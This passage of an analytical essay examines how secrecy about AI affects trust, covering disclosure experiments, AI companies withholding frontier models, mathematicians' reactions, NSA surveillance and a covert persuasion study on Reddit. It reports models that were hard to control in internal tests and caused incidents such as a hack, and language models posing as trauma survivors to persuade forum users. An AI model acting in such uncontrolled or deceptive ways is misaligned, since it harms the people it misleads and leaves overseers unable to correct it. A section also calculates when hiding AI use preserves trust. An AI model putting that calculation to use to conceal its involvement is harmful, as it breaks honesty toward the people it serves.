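- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the output. Trust also fell among evaluators who often used AI themselves, though it fell less among those who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to reduced legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that evaluators see using AI as a less proper way to do the job.

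Trust fell after both voluntary and compulsory admissions. Only a voluntary admission can be a sign of honesty, but any credit people gave for that honesty was too small to make up for what they had learned.

Part of the penalty must come from the AI use itself, because people who hear nothing about AI usually assume that a person did the work. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports research in which people disliked receiving AI-written messages but rarely suspected they had received one unless told. A second experiment seven months later found that people had not grown warier. However, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when evaluators already knew that AI was involved, so disclosure itself may also contribute to the penalty.

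Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, than when the user disclosed it. A sense of betrayal would produce this pattern.

### Later studies of disclosure

Other researchers have since found similar penalties in journalism. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists two such studies, from 2025 and 2026, along with one on advertising in which disclosure helped in some cases and hurt in others. All of this evidence is from American, Dutch and British samples. The penalty also predates chatbots and extends beyond writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning if they thought AI had made them.

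The clearest exception concerns research summaries. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers rated abstracts with different statements about how much a language model had contributed. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers who saw no statement speculated about where the text came from, while a statement settled suspicions and raised trust. Readers rated abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust, and abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity.

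These results are compatible if the effect of disclosure depends on what people would otherwise assume. Someone who believes a friend wrote an apology unaided can only be disappointed by disclosure. A reader of computer science abstracts already suspects that AI wrote them, and may be relieved to learn that it only edited them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the same problem on Amazon, where buyers know that AI wrote some of the books but not which ones, so they can suspect any author. As AI use spreads, failing to disclose how it was used may do more harm.

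How much to disclose is a separate question. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles from a fictional outlet. The articles in the first session carried no statement about AI. In the next two sessions, one group saw a one-line statement above each article, and the other saw a paragraph describing the AI's role and the human review, with an address for reporting errors.

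| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Share of articles whose source readers chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell for lifestyle articles but hardly changed for political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the detailed version because it seemed more transparent. Many of those who preferred the one-line version wanted a link to more detail.

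The study is too small and has too many design problems to settle how much detail is best. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research campus and dropped six who had failed to notice a disclosure, so the results exclude readers who overlook labels. The session without disclosure always came first, so boredom or practice could explain some of the change. The detailed statements also described more AI use than the one-line statements did. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one mentioned structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers who trusted the detailed version less may have done so because they thought AI had done more.

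### Governments that disclose their use of AI

There is less evidence about governments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 Belgian online experiment in which citizens read general information about the ethical use of AI in government. The information had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and their worries about privacy predicted their answers better.

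In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people read about decisions on tax, welfare and bail. In some versions humans made the decisions. In others AI was involved, and the text stressed its benefits or issues such as whether people could contest its decisions. Across all versions, trust in government averaged 3.0 out of 7 and the feeling of losing control averaged 5.0. About half of the answers favoured less AI in government. Participants were suspicious on average, but because the averages combine the human and AI versions, they can't show how much of the suspicion was due to AI.

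Neither experiment included an agency that hid its use of AI until a journalist exposed it. Adding this condition would be easy and would help show whether Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure applies to governments.

### When does hiding pay?

Someone who uses AI and cares only about being trusted is certain to lose some trust (*d*) by disclosing it. If they hide it, they lose nothing unless they are found out, and then they lose more (*e*). If the chance of being found out is *p*, they lose *p* × *e* on average by hiding it, so disclosure is better when *p* is greater than *d* / *e*.

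Schilke and Reimann's experiments give values of 16%, 18% and 20% for *d*. They also show that *e* is larger than *d*, but the values of *e* in this table are assumptions.

| Loss of trust after exposure | Professor (*d* = 16%) | Firm (*d* = 18%) | Designer (*d* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 36% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| 54% | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| 100% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

Each figure in the last three columns is the chance of exposure above which disclosing is better than hiding. If exposure reduces trust in a firm by 36%, for instance, the firm should disclose if it thinks exposure is more likely than not.

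The bottom row gives a limit that doesn't depend on guessing *e*. Nobody can lose more than all of their trust, so if only trust is at stake, a professor with less than a 16% chance of exposure does better by hiding AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy. But by their own numbers, hiding could be better for everyday messages, where hardly anyone suspects AI.

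Long-lasting secrets look worse because the risk of exposure accumulates. With a 5% chance of exposure each year, the cumulative chance passes 50% in the fourteenth year. A firm that would lose 36% after exposure should disclose at the start if it expects to keep using AI for longer than that. This ignores the benefit of being trusted in the meantime, which a firm may value more than its reputation fourteen years later. The penalty for disclosure may also shrink as AI becomes familiar, as Ober notes, and any fall in *d* lowers the threshold.

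Suspicion also strengthens the case for disclosure. Suppose a firm that stays silent loses 6% of its trust because people wonder what it is hiding. Disclosure avoids that loss, so the threshold becomes (*d* − 6) / (*e* − 6). With losses of 18% and 36%, it falls from 50% to 40%. If silence reduces trust as much as disclosure does, which may already be true of research abstracts, hiding never preserves more trust than disclosing.

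The best choice for one firm may be bad for everyone else. In Pakistan, parents turned away from doctors who had nothing to do with the CIA's ruse, and an exposed firm might also damage trust in its competitors. If other firms together lose as much trust as the exposed firm, the loss to society is 72% instead of 36%. Society would then be better off with disclosure whenever the chance of exposure is above 25%, but the firm would still prefer to hide until that chance reaches 50%. This gap is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, though a weaker one if disclosure by one firm also makes people distrust the others.

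The calculation also counts all trust as a benefit, including trust that a designer keeps only by hiding AI use from clients. That trust seems to benefit only the designer. The threshold is more useful for predicting what self-interested people and institutions will do than for deciding what they should do.

The same formula applies to a company that is withholding a powerful model, but the penalties are probably different. Learning that a company has such a model is not like learning that a designer took a shortcut, and it may impress or reassure some people. If announcing the model doesn't reduce trust at all, the threshold is zero and the company has no trust-based reason to hide it, however unlikely a leak is.

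### What short scenarios leave out

Although vignettes are artificial, Juhl and Hilpert cite a study in which several kinds of survey experiment generally predicted real behaviour well, except in a sample of students. That supports the method in general, but a paragraph of text can't easily reproduce some features of secrecy.

Each of Myrick's respondents read about a single secret operation, whereas citizens hear about one secret after another for years. They might get used to it, so that each new secret bothers them less, or they might forgive the first few and then stop believing anything they are told. Either response is consistent with Bayes' rule, depending on what people expected at the start.

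The respondents also had nothing at stake. Nobody in the German experiment had to live with the agreement, and the outlet that readers in Prajod and colleagues' study said they would subscribe to did not exist. Higher stakes could make people less tolerant of secrecy, or so eager for a good result that they stop caring how it came about.

The biggest omission is probably secrecy that affects the respondent personally. Myrick's operations took place in unnamed, distant countries. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that after the Tuskegee study was exposed, the people most like the victims reacted most strongly. Someone who learns that an agency secretly used AI to decide their own benefit claim may react very differently from someone who reads about a stranger's claim. This is a reason to treat Myrick's small penalties as a guide only to secrets that affect other people.

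Respondents who read a vignette also learn about the secret from a neutral narrator, and they believe it. In real cases, a leaker makes an accusation, the institution denies it, and the argument may last for months. If the denial turns out to be false, it can do as much damage as the secret.

Finally, nearly all of these experiments measure opinions, while morale also includes what people contribute. Economists can measure contributions with the public goods game, in which players decide over several rounds how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Researchers could give the fund a manager who uses an AI tool. Some groups would know this from the start, some would learn it halfway through from the manager, and some would learn it from another player. If contributions fell further in the last groups and stayed low, that would be direct evidence that exposure damages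 people's willingness to take part in a common effort.

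## AI models withheld from the public and the reaction to them

AI companies have now said publicly that they are withholding several models, so people can react to real cases as well as vignettes. Most of the evidence comes from statements, essays and polls, which show what people object to better than they show how much trust people have lost.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam or fake news. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Few people outside the field had wanted to use GPT-2, so the episode is poor evidence about whether the public resents having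 a technology withheld.

Anthropic first used its Mythos model internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to help these organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

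According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card on what Mythos could do. It had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling, and it announced no plan to sell this one. By April, therefore, people without access to Mythos knew it existed and could read about its capabilities.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when someone asks Fable for help with hacking or sensitive biology, it passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards. Anthropic was now withholding a few of the model's abilities from the public rather than the whole model. The company's Dianne Penn acknowledged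 that the safeguards also blocked some legitimate research at first.

### Restrictions requested by the government

Three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. Lawfare describes this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post, cites a Verge report that only a small group of business customers would get the model and that the administration would approve them one by one.

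| Model | Period | Who could use it | Who restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February to November 2019 | OpenAI and a few research partners | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | February 24 to April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | April 7 to June 9, 2026 | Anthropic and more than 50 chosen organisations | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Nobody in the general public | US government |
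| GPT-5.6 | First weeks of release, 2026 | A small group of business customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not say how the framework operates. Keeping that secret is harder to defend than keeping the test results secret. Thompson and Gutmann would let a government hide the details of a policy, but citizens can't judge this policy without knowing the rules for restricting a model.

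Fable's withdrawal was another chance to test for resentment, because the public got a frontier model, lost it after three days and had it back within three weeks. Surveys would have needed separate questions about Anthropic and the government, since users could reasonably blame either.

### What employees told Axios

By November the reason for withholding had changed. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third idea was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell products built with them.

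OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models.

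Mills's sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they are or how many of their colleagues disagree. But even the companies' replies weaken the most reassuring explanation for withholding a model, that competent people are keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals. That explanation fitted Mythos in April, but it doesn't fit a model that its own makers struggle to control, because such a model may do harm from inside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

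### Marketing, restraint or a mistake

*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* argues that the restrictions were superb marketing, because customers will want a product that the government considers too dangerous for them. Critics had made much the same complaint about GPT-2.

Outsiders had no good way to check whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic believed. In April they could read the model card but not run the model. Anthropic's partners could run it. One of them, Google, competes with Anthropic and so had a reason to expose any exaggeration, but it also benefited from being a partner. After June anyone could run Fable, but its safeguards diverted the requests that would have tested the claim. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, but that figure comes from Anthropic's own testing.

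Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which fits the marketing theory but could also mean that the model was more expensive to run. Anthropic also gave up months of sales to the general public. A company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and still profit from that belief, so its motives don't show whether it was right.

The blog post raises the suspicion that a government could use a pause to make models describe the world in the way it prefers. It offers no evidence that this happened, and argues that only publishing the models and the whole training process could rule it out. Bentham would have recognised the pattern, in which people who can't see what officials are doing during a delay assume whatever they already fear about them.

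The case for restraint is that the delay gave the partners time to fix flaws in software that billions of people depend on. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it because a model at that level posed little risk of catastrophe.

The essay's main objection is that Anthropic delayed the public's use of the model but not its own. If companies use their best models to build better ones, delaying release while development continues at full speed widens the gap between the models they use internally and those available to the public, so the public and most of the government form their views of AI from models that are already out of date. The essay recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use, and argues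 that a programme like Glasswing is not an adequate substitute for public release.

This argument rests on a hypothetical scenario, and its author calls the conclusion tentative. But it describes a harm to morale that discussions of access tend to leave out. People who can't use a model can't adjust to it gradually, so they may learn what it can do only after it has affected them.

### How mathematicians learned what the models could do

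In 2026, mathematicians repeatedly saw results from AI models that were withheld from the public. *OEIS Open* (2026), a paper on testing AI with unsolved problems, gives some of the dates. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a question about points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. On August 1, the company published results on ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

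OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven days later the company published the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By September 21 the model had solved more than 100 other open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later released 722 papers on 372 problems, an event mathematicians call the "Mathpocalypse". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some computing problems are.

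Some mathematicians took these developments very hard. In *Mathematicians need to act*, one writes that the August results "ruined my morning" and that leading colleagues were "crashing out". Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* quotes another who called the situation a "profound spiritual crisis".

Withholding doesn't seem to have caused most of this distress. *Mathematicians need to act* singles out the price of the August results, only about $2,000 at commercial rates, as the most striking thing about them, which is a complaint about how cheap the ability had become. One of the year's most famous results also came from a model the public could use. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and said that Fable 5 had found it.

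The mathematician Timothy Gowers had better access to AI models than most, but this did not protect him from a loss of purpose. He discloses in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that OpenAI gave him early access to some models, usually a few days before release, and free use of its best public ones. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He writes that one of the main motivations for this work disappeared when language models succeeded without any of the group's insights.

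### What the Fields medallists object to

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Their central claim was that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks, or tests that show off how capable a model is. Tao (2026) reproduces the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

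The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that a famous problem is valuable mainly because people who try to solve it develop new ideas, which others then simplify and teach. If a company produces the answer alone, the profession may get the result without the understanding. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work.

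The declaration does not object to withholding models, mention unreleased ones or ask for access to them. The closest it comes is saying that much will depend on "the humans in control of this new technology". Most of the medallists' complaints would have been just as strong if OpenAI had released its internal model first, and might have been stronger, since many more people could then have used it on famous problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly defends the companies by arguing that anyone with access to the models can already do such work, with or without the profession's approval.

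Many mathematicians agreed with the medallists, and nearly 8,000 had endorsed the declaration by September 22, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). Nobody counted those who read it and declined, some of whom had thoughtful reasons. Gowers agreed that the profession faces a crisis, but thought the text implied that mathematicians who care most about solving problems have the wrong attitude.

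*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two other criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a problem that can be solved with enough computing power was less difficult than people thought. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, thought it naive to expect companies to share the profession's goals. He added that universities had themselves spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced. Neither suggested that wider access would have addressed the medallists' concerns.

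### Mathematicians who do object to withholding

Some mathematicians had already complained about secrecy. In June thousands of them signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. Scientific American quotes Jim Portegies, a mathematician involved, as saying that technology companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

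The clearest objection to unreleased models came on September 29 from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had prompted the group's creation in response to the medallists' declaration. But Hairer, who signed the declaration and joined the group, writes that its nine members are unpaid, work independently and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

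AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by criticising companies that test advanced problems on models most scientists can't use, and asks them to stop. Capucci (2026), a mathematician, summarises its later remarks as saying that the companies would help the field more by giving all mathematicians equal access. In a Spanish review, Alonso (2026) explains the worry that unequal access could divide science into two ranks. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a blogger complains more personally that mathematicians compete for the same recognition when only some of them have the best models.

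AGMAI had asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. The survey concerned one particular case, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but gave no details. This was a shallow secret, and the group's first principle is that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. (That would be a bad rule for some subjects, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that both companies kept back in December.)

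The group also wants companies to publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of problems of similar difficulty that the model failed to solve. If a company withholds a model and publishes only its successes, outsiders will overestimate the model, and they can't correct the mistake by trying it themselves.

The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute that outsiders can't easily settle. Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. Releasing the model might not resolve the dispute, because people can use a model without learning what its maker trained it on.

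Such suspicions may change how mathematicians work. On September 9 Willison (2026) quoted a warning from Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, that even a rumour about someone's research could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Tao thought researchers might respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. That would be a real fall in morale, since sharing unfinished work is one of the main ways mathematicians contribute to a common effort. So far this is only a prediction, and the cause would be the fear of losing a race. An equally powerful public model might make that fear worse.

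Other behaviour suggests that mathematicians had not given up on their profession. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that mathematicians had founded an Association for Human Mathematics that same month, after planning it since before the Navier–Stokes result. Like the AIDS activists of the 1980s, they were angry but organised, and they knew which companies to address. Researchers could test Tao's prediction by counting the open problems and unfinished ideas that mathematicians posted before and after September, and checking whether the number fell most in fields that the companies had targeted.

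### Why polls can't attribute worry to withholding

Few people other than mathematicians have seen a company's unreleased model do the hardest part of their job. For the rest of the public, the only evidence comes from polls, mainly about AI in general. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Quinnipiac's September result on fears for human survival is consistent with this. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

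None of these findings is about secrecy or unequal access. The closest questions are still those from Quinnipiac, Verasight and AIPI about openness and safety checks. No poll appears to have asked people whether they mind that certain firms can use a model that the public can't.

Withholding is a poor explanation for the general worry about AI, partly because most of the worry came first. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The sharp rise followed the release of ChatGPT, which made a powerful AI model available to almost anyone with an internet connection. The figure was still about 50% in 2025, before Anthropic had built Mythos.

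The content of the worry doesn't fit well either. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be glad when a company holds a model back. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the dangers of AI. Green (2026) explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that the speed of development alarmed them. They wrote about this rather than unreleased models, which mathematicians had as much reason as anyone to resent.

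Attitudes also vary between countries in a way that withholding can't explain. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. American companies were keeping their strongest models from nearly all of these people. Withholding could still add to worry within each country.

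Too much happened in the United States in 2026 to attribute a national trend to one cause. In the same months that companies withheld models, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, young adults grew more sceptical about jobs, and newspapers reported a series of mathematical breakthroughs. Several of those stories were about withheld models, but readers could have been alarmed by what the models did without caring who could use them.

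A real effect might be too small for ordinary polls to detect. Suppose one American in five has heard that companies are holding back powerful models, and the news makes an extra 10% of those people worried about AI. The share of Americans who are worried would then rise by only 2 percentage points. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance, so they couldn't reliably detect the change, although it would matter to the people affected.

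Pollsters could learn more by first asking respondents whether they had heard that companies were withholding models, and then what they thought the reason was. People may trust a company more if they believe it is keeping a dangerous tool from criminals, but they have little reason to be reassured by the same decision if they believe the company can't control what it has built.

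## Covert surveillance and covert AI use

Covert use can give people a more personal grievance than withholding does, because someone has used the technology on them. The best-measured recent case began on 6 June 2013, when *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records and, through a programme called PRISM, obtaining data from large technology companies. A year later, 87% of US adults had heard at least a little about the surveillance.

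### How uncertainty restrains people

The leaks let researchers look for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful behaviour because someone may be watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) gives two explanations for this effect. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people fear prosecution and don't trust the courts to recognise their innocence. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, thinks they also worry about lesser harms, such as officials labelling them as deviant or someone leaking their records.

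Uncertainty can spread this caution far beyond the people an agency watches. Suppose the agency reads the browsing records of 10,000 people in a population of a million. The other 990,000 could read what they liked if everyone knew who was being watched, but when nobody knows, each person faces a 1% chance of being watched. They will avoid a page if 1% of the harm they fear outweighs the value of reading it. An article about dirty bombs is worth little to most people, so a small risk may put them off. If a tenth of the population decides this way, 100,000 people hold back, ten times as many as the agency watches.

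PRISM restrained hardly anyone while it was a deep secret, one whose existence the public didn't suspect. The leaks made it a shallow secret, because people then knew about the programme but not whether it had monitored them. Studies of the leaks therefore measure the effect of learning about surveillance.

There were reasons to expect mass surveillance to have no effect on behavior. Tucker points out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that mass surveillance singles nobody out, whereas a driver who sees a police car has some reason to think the police are interested in them.

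### Wikipedia traffic after the leaks

Penney identified 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Using an interrupted time series, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines in June 2013.

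As a check that the topics were sensitive, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. This would be consistent with a chilling effect on some readers but not most.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Down 34% | No significant change |
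| The same without "Hamas" | Down 24% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 30 of the most sensitive | Down 26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| Domestic security agencies | Down 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | Down 2%, not significant | Kept falling as before |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Kept rising |

The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the article on Hamas, whose readership surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. There is a good statistical reason to leave it out, but the article got more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the leaks, so caution didn't stop people from looking up a subject they urgently wanted to understand.

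The comparison with articles on security agencies is not clear-cut, because falls of 19% and 26% are not very different, even though only the larger was statistically significant. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls became 7% and 25%, which supports the chilling effect much better. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical model.

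### Did the fall begin before the leaks?

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and later used Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In the *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he points out that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May. Many people presumably looked up explosives after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, so views would have fallen in June as interest faded, even without Snowden's leaks.

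Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, called this analysis flawed. Penney tested other months as the turning point and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg answered that these models all allowed only one turning point, so they could not show whether several events had moved the figures.

A second problem is that the data include only desktop views, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted in an otherwise admiring review. According to Salzberg, mobile devices accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia views at the start of the study and 32% at the end. If total readership had stayed the same, this shift alone would have cut desktop views by about 23%, or a little under 1% a month. It could explain much of the slow decline after June 2013, but not a sudden drop of a quarter.

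Salzberg also extended the data to 2018, roughly adjusting for mobile use, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels. Each expert was working for one side of a lawsuit, but the objections about April and mobile phones can be checked against the data. A short-lived chilling effect remains plausible, but the evidence for a permanent one is weak.

### Google searches and surveys

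Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms during 2013, in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters judged which terms might get someone into trouble with the government and which might embarrass them in front of a friend. Tucker's summary of the results appears in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). American searches for the terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5% after the leaks about NSA surveillance. Users abroad searched less for those terms and for personal ones such as "eating disorder". Tucker had not expected to find an effect, while Marthews, who ran a digital rights campaign group, had.

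Some press coverage claimed much more than the study found. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, when the change was small.

The effect may not have lasted. Google supplied adjusted index figures instead of raw counts, the data stopped in December 2013, and some people may have moved to another search engine. Salzberg notes that a later version of the study, which adjusted for more variables, appears to find a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Penney also describes Sören Preibusch's work on Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour at once but soon went back to their old habits.

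Surveys suggest a larger reaction. In one by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of American writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. In another, a quarter of the Americans who knew about the programmes said they had changed how they used technology. But people often claim to protect their privacy more than they do, so the traffic data are better evidence of behaviour, despite their faults.

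None of these studies measured trust in the government, and it can't be inferred from reading habits alone. Someone who avoids an article about explosives may still think the NSA is competent and well-meaning, and losing all faith in the agency may not stop people from reading whatever they like.

Secrecy also made it harder to challenge surveillance in court. ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA* recounts that the US Supreme Court dismissed an earlier challenge in 2013 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had spied on them. Snowden said this ruling contributed to his decision to leak the documents. The Wikimedia case also failed, after the government argued that hearing it would reveal state secrets.

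### AI accounts on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI models were on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, without telling its nearly four million members. Members post opinions and invite strangers to argue against them. A member who is persuaded awards the other person a "delta", and the researchers used this public record of successful arguments to measure persuasiveness.

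Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments responded only to the member's post. For others, a second model guessed the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers checked the comments before posting them, but they let the models invent identities. One account claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

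In a draft of the results, 9% to 18% of the AI comments earned deltas, compared with about 3% of ordinary users' comments. The comparison is imperfect because people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, but it suggests that the accounts were unusually persuasive.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in late April. The moderators said the experiment had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission if asked. They also filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to stop publication. Many members were furious, especially about the invented trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action.

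The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the findings were important and the risks minimal. As the anger spread, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

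The researchers had argued that society needed to know how well such manipulation works, because people with worse motives could do the same. The argument is serious, but it doesn't explain why the models had to pose as abuse survivors. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving any members.

This reaction is evidence of anger, mostly among people who chose to comment. It doesn't show that members took part less or became less willing to change their minds. The forum's posts and deltas are public, so researchers could measure how they changed after the announcement and compare that with changes in activity on similar forums, much as Penney did with Wikipedia.

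### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

New Orleans has had two scandals over police use of facial recognition. In 2020, the local news site The Lens reported that the police used it, which city officials had denied for years. The city council banned it that December. In 2022, after violent crime had risen, the council allowed the police to use it again to find particular suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. Trained examiners at a state centre had to check any match, and the police had to report their searches to the council.

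In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the police had been getting around these rules for about two years. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software found a match, it alerted officers by phone. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, including some for nonviolent offences. Most of the police reports the newspaper examined didn't mention facial recognition, and the department had left these cases out of its reports to the council.

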